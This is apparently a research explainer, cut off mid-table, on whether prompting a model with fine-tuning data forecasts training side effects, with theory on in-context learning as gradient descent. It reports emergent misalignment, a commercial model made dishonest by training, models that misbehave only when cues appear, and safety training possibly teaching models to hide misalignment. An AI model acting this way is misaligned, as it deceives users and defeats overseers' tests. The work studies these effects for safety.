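# Can in-context prompting forecast what fine-tuning will do to a model's behavior?

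## The question, and what a useful forecast would have to do

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a chosen dataset. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and its output depends on its weights, which are usually billions of numbers set by earlier training. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. Developers use it to give a general-purpose model a particular skill or manner. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning, the dataset is a list of prompts, each paired with the response the developer wants.

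Such training can also change how the model behaves on subjects the dataset never touches, and developers usually discover this after training. One proposed shortcut is to put samples of the dataset into the model's prompt before training and watch how the model behaves. The idea rests on a theory that learning from a prompt resembles learning by training. Experimental results have varied a good deal from case to case.

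### One dataset, used twice

Take a small dataset about birds. Each prompt asks for the name of a species, and each response gives an outdated name, one that a nineteenth-century naturalist might have used. Call the prompts xᵢ, the responses yᵢ and the model's weights θ. For every prompt the model assigns some probability to the listed response, and training lowers the loss

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

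which is small when those probabilities are high. It does so by gradient descent, a long series of small steps θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. At the end the developer has new weights θ′ and can throw the bird pairs away. Their effect is now part of the model and goes with it into every conversation.

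The same pairs can go into a prompt instead. A user pastes in a dozen bird questions with their old-fashioned answers, adds a new bird question, and may well get an old-fashioned name back. This is in-context learning, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "example learning without parameter training". The weights stay at θ, and the effect ends with the conversation. Each pasted pair is a demonstration. Demonstrations convey the rule that links question to answer and, as *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) points out, also the format of the exchange and the kind of input to expect.

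In these terms, the question is whether p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ), the untuned model's answers given k demonstrations, resembles p(y | x; θ′), the fine-tuned model's answers given none. When x is another question about birds, we should expect some resemblance, because the model can learn the rule either way. It is harder to predict whether the answers will be similar when x has nothing to do with birds.

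### Side effects, and why anyone wants to know early

A side effect is a change in behavior outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) count a domain as out-of-domain if the training set does not represent it. For the bird dataset, a question about sparrows is in-domain and a question about the current year is out-of-domain. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the bird dataset has the side effect of giving models the persona of someone living in the nineteenth century. A persona is a coherent character whose manner and values the answers express.

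That result is an example of weird generalization, in which training on narrow and often harmless facts broadly changes a model's persona or worldview. Emergent misalignment is a related effect in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful or hostile behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) summarizes the case that gave the effect its name, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

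Researchers built both of those datasets on purpose, but a commercial developer has also produced a side effect by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. The dishonest conduct did not reappear in the testing company Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, but profits fell. Starting from $500, Opus 4.7 had finished the simulated year with $10,937 at its maximum effort setting, and Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992. Anthropic attributes the drop to the new model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

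In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) attribute this incident to a "business skill dataset" and say it was discovered after deployment. Anthropic, however, writes of "training" and "training environments", which may mean scored simulated tasks with no prompt-and-response pairs. The incident is good evidence that unforeseen side effects reach commercial models, but weaker evidence that pasting samples into a prompt would have caught this one, since there may have been no such pairs to paste.

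When developers catch a side effect only after training, they have wasted the run, and the remedies have their own drawbacks. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the usual remedies, further safety training or a search for the offending examples, as slow and expensive. They add that repeated safety training can fit the model to the tests that exposed the problem, and may even train it to hide its misalignment. Reading the data beforehand doesn't help much either. In the study by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers looked through datasets with known side effects and tried to name a behavior the data induced. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

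Against this, a few hundred queries to an existing model are cheap.

### The prompt forecast as a procedure

A prompt forecast runs as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of k pairs from the candidate dataset.
2. Put them in the untuned model's prompt as demonstrations.
3. Add one test question from outside the dataset's domain and record the answer. Open a fresh conversation, with the same demonstrations, for each further question, and repeat every question several times, because answers vary by chance.
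4. Score the answers, usually with a second language model that follows a written rubric.
5. Put the same questions to the untuned model with no demonstrations, score those answers too, and take the difference.

To check the forecast, someone has to fine-tune the model after all and put the same questions to it with an empty prompt.

Prompting experiments can be small. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, asked each question 20 times, which gave 100 answers at each value of k, and had a small model grade alignment from 0 to 100. They describe prompting as much cheaper and faster to experiment with than fine-tuning.

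Each step involves a choice that can change the result. When filling the prompt, for example, one has to choose how to present the data. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented fixed sets of harmful answers either as demonstrations or as documents for the model to consult, and the model they mainly studied behaved very differently in the two cases. Demonstrations seem closer to fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the responses in its dataset, because they show the model responses to continue in the same way rather than claims to evaluate. This argument rests on resemblance, however.

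The test questions matter as much. If they are too close to the training domain, the forecast measures only imitation. Liu and colleagues used an established set of 64 questions for detecting emergent misalignment, then repeated the analysis on the 35 that were unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or similar topics. Questions can also be too far from the training data. *Conditional misalignment* documents fine-tuned models that behave well on standard tests but misbehave when the questions contain cues from that data. For such a model, a prompt-based forecast of misbehavior would look wrong on the standard questions and right on the ones with cues.

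A prompt crammed with odd examples can produce muddled text that a judge then marks down, so scoring has to separate incoherence from misalignment. Liu and colleagues had their judge score alignment and coherence separately, each out of 100, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Comparing against an empty prompt is also imperfect, because any long prompt may shift a model's answers somewhat. In one of their experiments, they therefore paired every harmful document with a safe one on the same subject, matched in length to within two words. A prompt forecast can use the same control by comparing the candidate dataset with harmless data in the same format.

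### Direction, size and order

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time before fine-tuning, 4% with demonstrations in its prompt, and 20% after fine-tuning. The forecast from prompting correctly predicts an increase but greatly underestimates it. That is good enough for a developer deciding whether to examine a dataset more closely. It is worse than no forecast for a developer who has promised a customer a rate below 5%, because it wrongly suggests that the fine-tuned model will meet that limit.

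Size is the most demanding target, partly because a dataset does not have a single effect size. It has one for each way of training on it. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on narrow sets of unsafe or flattering answers while varying the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. They measured how often the trained-in behavior showed up inside and outside the training domain, and found that the two rates rise and fall together along a line:

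Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and α and β are constants fitted for each pair of domains. When one model was left out of the fit, lines fitted on the other models predicted its out-of-domain rates with a median R² (the share of variation the prediction accounts for) of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. This method forecasts the size of the effect, but it needs the in-domain rate after fine-tuning, so it can only be used once the model has been trained.

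A prompt has no learning rate and no number of passes through the data. The number of demonstrations can be varied, but it is unclear how many demonstrations correspond to how much training. A prompt forecast could therefore get the size of nearly every effect wrong and still indicate which datasets are worse than others. A developer choosing among several candidate datasets may need only that ranking.

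### Scoring the forecaster

A yes-or-no forecast can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a side effect that the forecast failed to predict, and it lets a harmful model through. This happened with the bird names, where Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples in the prompt and saw essentially no change of persona. A false alarm is a predicted side effect that training does not produce, and it makes developers discard useful data. The vending-machine figures give some idea of what discarded training can be worth.

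Rank correlation is the natural measure for forecasts of order. It compares two rankings and runs from −1, for exactly reversed, to 1, for identical. Suppose a forecaster predicts that four datasets will raise the rate of harmful answers by 2, 5, 9 and 20 points, and fine-tuning raises it by 1, 12, 8 and 30. The forecast has the two middle datasets in the wrong order. Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, where d is the difference in rank for each dataset and n is the number of datasets. Dividing every prediction by ten would not change the score, so a high rank correlation is not evidence that the predicted sizes are accurate.

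AUROC applies when the outcome is yes or no but the forecaster gives a graded score. It is the chance that the forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. With two harmful datasets and three harmless ones, there are six such pairs, and a forecaster that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC also does not depend on the absolute level of the scores.

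Plain accuracy can mislead badly. In the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, each case combines a model, a dataset and a type of failure, and only about 22% of the test cases turned out positive. A forecaster that always answers "no" is therefore right about 78% of the time without distinguishing between cases. For this reason, they also report accuracy on a resampled set, half positive and half negative, and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. On cases with a 22% base rate, always answering 22% scores about 0.17, so a forecaster that scores 0.2 on them does worse than one that gives the base rate every time.

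The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate. If 22 of 100 cases were harmful, a forecaster that catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones would raise about 18 true alarms and 16 false ones. If only 2 were harmful, it would raise fewer than two true alarms and roughly 20 false ones. The lower rate may be closer to ordinary practice, since Chen and colleagues designed many of their datasets to cause failures.

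The outcome that a forecast has to match is itself somewhat unstable. Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's behavior a little, so Chen and colleagues count a case as positive only if the rise in the behavior is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless data produces in the same model. Ye and colleagues require a rate above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untuned model, and they report that a second training run on some of their datasets does not reproduce the side effect. A forecast checked against only one training run may therefore be marked wrong because of random variation in that run.

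### Watching a model and asking it

A researcher can also show a model the bird pairs and ask how likely training on them would be to cause, say, deception. This use of a prompt is easy to confuse with the procedure above. Chen and colleagues tested it with simple forecasters that read 100 training examples and return a probability. In some runs, the forecaster is the same model that is due for fine-tuning.

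In a prompt forecast, the researcher asks the model an ordinary question, such as what year it is or how to make money quickly, and observes how demonstrations in the prompt change the answer. This works if the demonstrations shift the model's behavior in the same way as gradient steps. The researcher could instead ask the model to predict the effect of training, but the answer's accuracy would depend on what the model can work out about fine-tuning and the data. The two methods can give different results. For example, a model might correctly predict that training on the bird names would give it a Victorian manner, yet still name the present year when asked for the date with those names in its prompt. Poor predictions from the model are therefore not evidence against prompt forecasts, and a model that reasons well about training data may still behave differently from its fine-tuned successor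 when given that data in a prompt.

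## Linear regression: where reading examples equals a step of gradient descent

The idea that demonstrations act on a model like gradient steps has its clearest support in linear regression, the task of fitting a line to points. Researchers showed in 2022 and 2023 that a suitable network given the points as input makes exactly the same prediction as a linear model that has taken one step of gradient descent on them. The theory behind prompt forecasts grew out of this result. But the networks in the proofs are far simpler than a language model, and researchers have disputed ever since how much of the result carries over.

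### One step of training, by hand

Linear regression predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by a weight w. For N training pairs, the squared loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 the term w xᵢ drops out, so one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = w₁ x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

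The right-hand side no longer contains the weight. It is a sum of the training answers, each multiplied by the product of its input and the new one. If the inputs are lists of numbers, xᵢ · x is their dot product, which is large when the two lists point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. So one step of gradient descent, starting from a weight of zero, predicts by adding up the training answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input.

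With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum of yᵢxᵢ is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. A step size of 0.2 then gives w₁ = 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 1 × 3 = 3. Weighting the answers gives the same prediction. The first answer gets a weight of 1 × 3 = 3 and the second a weight of 2 × 3 = 6, so the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3.

The line that fits both points is y = 2x, which predicts 6. The first step covered half the distance, and each later step halves the remaining gap, so the second brings the prediction to 4.5 and the third to 5.25. With a step size of 0.4, the first step would reach 6, and with a step size of 1 it would overshoot to 15.

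### The same sum inside an attention layer

Current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. At a given position, attention computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector kᵢ from every position it can draw on. It then adds up the corresponding value vectors vᵢ, giving more weight to positions whose keys resemble the query. In ordinary attention, a function called softmax turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, so its output is simply

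Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

If each value is a training answer yᵢ, each key is a training input xᵢ and the query is the new input x, then the output of linear attention, multiplied by η/N, is the prediction from the previous section. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit weights for a linear attention layer that computes this prediction, and extends the construction to gradient descent that starts from nonzero weights. Stacking several such layers gives several steps of gradient descent. The construction needs each xᵢ to be in the same position as its yᵢ. In text they occupy separate positions, but the paper also shows that an earlier attention layer can copy them into one.

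The layer's own weights don't change. Its output equals that of a small linear model that has taken a training step, but that model is only a way of describing the calculation.

The factor η/N is also part of the layer's weights, so it was fixed by earlier training. With this factor constant, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly doubles the length of the step that linear attention takes.

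### What trained networks compute

A construction of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not produce them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks. Each task had ten examples, and each input was a list of ten numbers. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent at the best step size, and found identical losses and nearly identical predictions. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones did not reduce performance. The match also held for inputs larger than any in training.

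Deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely. Networks with two and five layers outperformed two and five steps of gradient descent, respectively, and von Oswald and colleagues had to add a correction for the shape of the data before the predictions matched. The agreement was even worse with softmax attention. The researchers described their findings as "restricted to small Transformers and simple regression problems", but suggested that language models might learn from prompts through similar mechanisms.

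Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers on the same sort of task and compared each one with textbook methods. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not close. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large weights. Networks with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which finds the exact best fit. When the training answers contained random noise, the large networks instead made the best possible predictions given the noise level and the distribution of the true weights. This result also fits a rival account, in which a prompt updates a model's beliefs about its task.

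So even for regression, gradient descent describes mainly the shallowest networks. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found further evidence for this in a 12-layer network. They read off a prediction after every layer and looked for the algorithm whose successive steps matched. The best fit was Iterative Newton, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

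The two points above show how Newton's method differs from gradient descent. The exact weight is Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = 10/5 = 2, and Newton's method finds it by improving an estimate M of 1/5 with the rule M ← 2M − 5M². Starting from M = 0.1, its predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent, starting from the same prediction of 3, gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. Gradient descent halves the relative error at each step, while Newton's method squares it.

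The gap widens when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. If one direction is a hundred times steeper than another, a step size that removes the error in the steep direction in one step reduces the error in the flat one by only 1% per step. The flat direction then needs about 460 steps to bring its error down to a hundredth. On data with this hundredfold ratio, Fu and colleagues found that gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. Their 12-layer transformer matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, with each layer in the middle of the network equivalent to about three iterations. A 12-layer network could not plausibly perform 2,000 separate gradient steps.

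This dispute is partly about terminology. The correction that von Oswald and colleagues added also accounts for curvature, and Fu and colleagues note that a later group found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method. The choice of algorithm matters little for forecasting the result of full training, because both methods reach the same least-squares fit if they start from zero and run long enough. A deep transformer given the points would therefore agree with a linear model fully trained on them, but not with one trained only briefly. In the example, the prompt would give nearly 6, while one step of training would give only 3.

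### From regression to language models

In December 2022, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, carried the idea over to language models. They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and split the remaining sum into two parts, one for the text of the question and one for the demonstrations. This gives

(W₀ + ΔW) q, with ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

where W₀ is what attention would compute with no demonstrations and ΔW adds up one term per position in the demonstrations. A gradient update to a linear layer has the same form, a sum of error signals multiplied by inputs. Dai and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is a kind of implicit fine-tuning.

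The algebra alone is weak evidence that a language model performs gradient descent when it reads examples. Any sum of vector products has this form, but it is a gradient update only if the vᵢ are errors, the differences between the model's current answers and the right ones. In regression from zero weights, this requirement is easy to meet because the model's initial answers are all zero, so each error is the right answer with its sign reversed. The general formula doesn't require a language model's value vectors to be errors.

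They also ran an experiment, on two GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards. They gave each model up to 32 labeled examples from one of six text-classification tasks, either in the prompt or as training data. To keep the comparison close, they trained only the matrices that produce keys and values, passed over the examples once, and kept them in the same order as in the prompt. These are the accuracies in percent for the smaller model:

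| Task | No demonstrations | After fine-tuning | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five levels) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| MR (film reviews) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| CB (does one text imply another) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

Dai and colleagues instead emphasized that demonstrations also corrected most of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, averaging 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. But the prompted model was right on most questions anyway. On SST2, it correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrected. Any method that accurate would probably have a high overlap with fine-tuning.

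In the table, prompting is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning helps. On SST2, the gain was 22 points from prompting and 3 from fine-tuning. Prompting is better at predicting which tasks gain most. Ranking the six tasks by gain under each method gives a Spearman correlation of 0.71 for the smaller model and, from the corresponding figures, 0.77 for the larger. But six tasks are too few to rely on, and any method has more room to help on tasks where a model starts out poorly, which could explain some of the correlation. The figures also cover only the trained task, not the side effects of fine-tuning.

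### Checking the similarity measures

For more direct evidence, Dai and colleagues compared activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes while processing text. They measured how demonstrations and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, then took the cosine between the two changes. A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The cosine averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with roughly zero for random changes.

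*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every vector to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Let z be the original output, and suppose that prompting adds a random vector r and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′, each large enough to double the length. After scaling, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine is 1/4, which is higher than either of the reported averages. The example doesn't prove that random noise produced those averages, but when Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling for the smaller model, its average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

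They also repeated the comparison on a network with random weights, which cannot learn anything useful from a prompt. The random network scored 0.09 on SST2 and the trained one 0.05, and the random network scored at least as high on three of the other four tasks. Because the similarity appears even without in-context learning, it cannot be evidence of how in-context learning works. Results were more mixed on a second measure, which compares changes in how attention distributes its weight across positions. The trained network scored 0.31 on SST5 and the random one 0.05, but the random network scored slightly higher on two tasks.

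Another objection is that information reaches the layers in a different order in prompting than in fine-tuning. When a model processes a prompt, the demonstrations can affect layer 5 only through layers 1 to 4. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 comes back from the final answer, so it also depends on every layer above. Deutch and colleagues designed a form of gradient descent that respects the prompt's order by updating each layer using the error in that layer's own next-word prediction. This raised the average cosine from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They present this as a sign that a looser correspondence might hold. The better match is awkward for forecasting because it comes from a training method developers do not use.

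Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separated two claims that had been conflated: that there are transformer weights that carry out gradient descent on a prompt, and that ordinary language models, trained to predict text, have such weights. The regression work supports the first claim, but using a prompt to forecast fine-tuning requires something like the second. The networks in that work were trained only on sequences of regression examples. The hand-built weights also differ from those of a real model. In LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

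Shen and colleagues then tested LLaMA-7B on four classification tasks, using one to eight examples either in the prompt or as training data. They compared the ten most likely next words under each method. Prompting and fine-tuning had fewer of these words in common than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. This was still true when they trained only one matrix in one layer to approximate the small implicit model in the regression theory.

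Full-batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter, but it strongly affected prompted answers. Reordering the examples changed these answers more than it changed those of models trained with two common methods that process examples in sequence. A prompt forecast should therefore average over several random orders of the demonstrations, because the result from a single order may be specific to that order.

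The training in this experiment was not much like a developer's. Shen and colleagues trained on at most eight examples, making 200 passes over them, and they acknowledge that gradient descent tends to overfit on so few. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on AGNews rose from 42% with eight examples to 69% with 512. This overfitting may explain some of the gap between prompting and training. A fairer comparison for forecasting would compare a prompt containing a few dozen demonstrations with training on thousands of examples, but neither Shen and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues ran one.

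### A context as a change of weights

Most of the regression proofs leave out softmax, which real transformers use. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) includes it in a one-layer network that sorts points into classes, and shows that the layer can still take a gradient step, but with a step size that depends on the new input. The step is smaller when many examples lie close to that input. In fine-tuning, the step size doesn't depend on the new input, because training ends before the model receives it.

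The same difficulty appears in a more general result. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block equals the effect of a particular change in the block's weights. Let x be the question, a the output of the attention layer when x stands alone, and a* the output when demonstrations come first. Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP, which receives this output. For a simplified block, the change is

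ΔW = W (a* − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Checking it takes one line. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖²,

(W + ΔW) a = W a + W (a* − a) = W a*

Given the question alone, the altered block outputs exactly what the original block outputs when it also has the demonstrations. The matrix ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, the simplest kind of nonzero change. It is also the smallest change that produces this match. Real blocks also add their input back to their output, so their formula needs a second term that changes a vector. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a 10-layer transformer trained for regression, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

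But a and a* depend on the question, so ΔW does too. Suppose that W leaves its input unchanged, and that two questions, each asked alone, give attention outputs of (1, 0) and (2, 0). Suppose also that demonstrations move the first output to (1, 1) and leave the second where it was. A fixed matrix that adds (0, 1) to the first output must add (0, 2) to the second, because the second is twice the first, so no single matrix can reproduce the effect of the demonstrations on both questions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one change and applies it to every question. Dherin and colleagues draw the same distinction and write that a single fixed update cannot in general represent a context exactly.

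The theorem's generality also limits what it can show about learning. It holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including random ones. Dherin and colleagues also showed that the changes build up word by word in the form of gradient descent, but they add that any sequence of additions can take this form if the loss is chosen to suit. Their evidence for a real resemblance comes from an experiment on a transformer already trained for regression, where the implicit changes and ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This result is encouraging, but it too is limited to regression.

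Later work has extended the exact result, though it still depends on the question. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for blocks like those in Gemma, Google's family of open models, provided that certain internal values are not zero. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves another version and confirms it on regression, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

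*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) looks for one fixed change that approximates a prompt's effect on many questions, choosing the one with the smallest total error across a set of representative examples. Dherin and colleagues tried a similar compromise on a one-layer regression network, and it worked better on new questions as the number of sample questions grew to 100. So a fixed change can approximate a prompt, at least for questions like the samples. The choice of samples matters for forecasting side effects, because there is no particular reason to expect a change fitted to questions about birds to be accurate for questions about politics.

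Showing that some weight change imitates a prompt also doesn't show that fine-tuning would produce that change. Context distillation aims for it deliberately. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes the method as training a model to reproduce its own prompted outputs, so the targets are the answers the model gave with the demonstrations in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the dataset's responses as targets, and the optimizer can fit them through any weight change that lowers the loss, regardless of that change's effects elsewhere.

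### A theorem that assumes unlimited resources

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) tries to prove a more ambitious claim, that prompting can approximate whatever supervised fine-tuning does to a model. Its main theorem states that for any fine-tuned model and any error ε > 0, some prompting technique with some number of examples brings the untuned model's output probabilities within ε of the fine-tuned model's. If this held for practical prompts, using prompts to forecast the effects of fine-tuning would need little further justification.

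The proof assumes that the model has unlimited context and computing power, that the fine-tuning dataset is available, and that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can. The dataset assumption is the easiest to meet, because a developer making a forecast has the data. The conclusion follows almost automatically from the other two. Fine-tuning is itself a computation, so a machine that can run any program could run the whole training procedure on the data and then answer as the trained model would, but this wouldn't avoid the computation that training requires.

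Also, Turing-completeness describes what transformers can do with the right weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that transformers need specific parameter settings to carry out a given algorithm. A developer's model got its weights from predicting text, and there is no guarantee that those weights include a general-purpose computer that a list of demonstrations would activate.

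The proof then moves from arbitrary programs to ordinary demonstrations, relying on the claim that a model given enough examples will infer the right task. The theorems on dataset size put any error from failing to infer it in a separate term, η (unrelated to the step size above), which Sharma assumes is small. But η is the difference between what a model does with examples in its prompt and what those examples show it should do. A forecaster needs to know whether that difference is small, and the paper reports no experiments that measure it.

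The figures are also hard to use. In Sharma's worked example, matching the next-word probabilities for 100 contexts to within an error of 0.1, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, takes about 4.6 billion samples. The theorem draws those samples from the fine-tuned model's own probabilities, so the model whose behavior we want to predict must already exist. Sharma gives much smaller numbers for limited contexts, such as 500 examples for a simple classifier, but these keep the η term and assume that the examples resemble the question, which they don't when the question is about side effects.

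### Where a side effect would have to come from

In linear regression itself, side effects cannot occur in any interesting sense. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. However long the training lasts, it changes the prediction for a new input x by

Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ · x)

for some numbers cᵢ. If x is at right angles to every training input, all the dot products are zero and the prediction stays put. Training on the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, cannot alter the answer for (0, 3). A linear attention layer computes a sum of the same form and leaves that answer alone too. Prompting and training agree perfectly about such out-of-domain inputs, because neither has any effect on them.

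A network that first converts its inputs into features can behave differently. Von Oswald and colleagues covered this case by placing an MLP, m, before the attention layer, so that the similarity between two inputs becomes m(xᵢ) · m(x). A question about sparrows and a question about the current year share few words, but m might represent an old-fashioned bird name and a date with some of the same features, such as ones for historical period. Training on bird names would then shift answers about the year. As long as m stays fixed, a prompt and a gradient step still produce the same shift, so prompting would predict this side effect.

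Fine-tuning a language model normally changes m, because it changes weights throughout the network, including those that compute the features. Two subjects that had little in common before training may therefore have more in common afterward. Demonstrations do not change these weights. The equivalence in regression does not cover any part of a side effect that comes from altered features, so a prompt forecast could miss that part entirely. This may be one reason the bird names changed a model's persona in training but had almost no such effect in Berczi, Kim and colleagues' prompts, although regression experiments cannot settle it.

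The theory gives some reason to expect that prompting and training will move a model's answers in the same direction on questions close to the demonstrations, though often by different amounts. It gives no such reason for distant questions. A practical test of this limited expectation is to rank training examples by prompting, since a ranking needs only the correct order of their effects, not their exact sizes.

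## Ranking training examples by prompting

In-context probing scores a training example by using it as a demonstration and checking whether it helps an untuned model answer other questions. A developer can then fine-tune on only the highest-scoring examples. If a demonstration acts like a gradient step, this ranking should match the one that training would give. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* and found good agreement when the training examples and test questions were of the same kind, but very little otherwise.

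### From choosing demonstrations to choosing training data

The method began as a way to write better prompts. In *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, Nguyen and Wong (2023) tried many random sets of demonstrations and calculated each example's in-context influence as the average accuracy of prompts that included it minus the average accuracy of prompts without it. They used these scores to pick demonstrations and did no fine-tuning.

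Later that year, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to training data in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*. They cited Dai and colleagues' account of in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and called prompting "a promising avenue to predict the effects of instruction tuning". They took each of the 52,002 instruction-response pairs in Alpaca, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, put it in LLaMA-7B's prompt, and recorded the share of 1,000 test items for which it made the correct answer more likely.

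They then fine-tuned the model on the 7,525 examples that scored above 0.8. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 32.5% of the time, compared with 25.4% after training on all of Alpaca. Training on the 9,542 examples that scored 0.5 or less gave a win rate of only 11.0%.

The score was useful for choosing data, but this doesn't show that demonstrations act like gradient steps. Good demonstrations might simply be clear, well-written answers, which would also make good training data. Testing the analogy requires comparing an example's effect in a prompt with its effect in training.

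### Three scores for one example

Here z = (x, y) is a candidate training example and z′ = (x′, y′) is a test item. Jiao and colleagues computed three scores for each candidate.

The in-context probing score is the share of test items for which

log p(y′ | x, y, x′; θ) > log p(y′ | x′; θ)

In other words, it counts how often the demonstration makes the right answer more likely.

The one-step score replaces the demonstration with a single gradient step on the candidate, θ̂ = θ − η∇L(z; θ), and counts how often log p(y′ | x′; θ̂) is higher than log p(y′ | x′; θ).

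The gradient product estimates the effect of that step without taking it. For a small step,

L(z′; θ̂) − L(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇L(z′; θ) · ∇L(z; θ)

When this product is positive, a step that lowers the loss on the candidate also lowers it on the test item.

Suppose the candidate's gradient is (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.01, and three test items have gradients (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0). The probabilities of the right answers might then be as follows.

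| Test item | No demonstration | With demonstration | After one step | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.206 | 3 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.099 | −1 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.404 | 1 |

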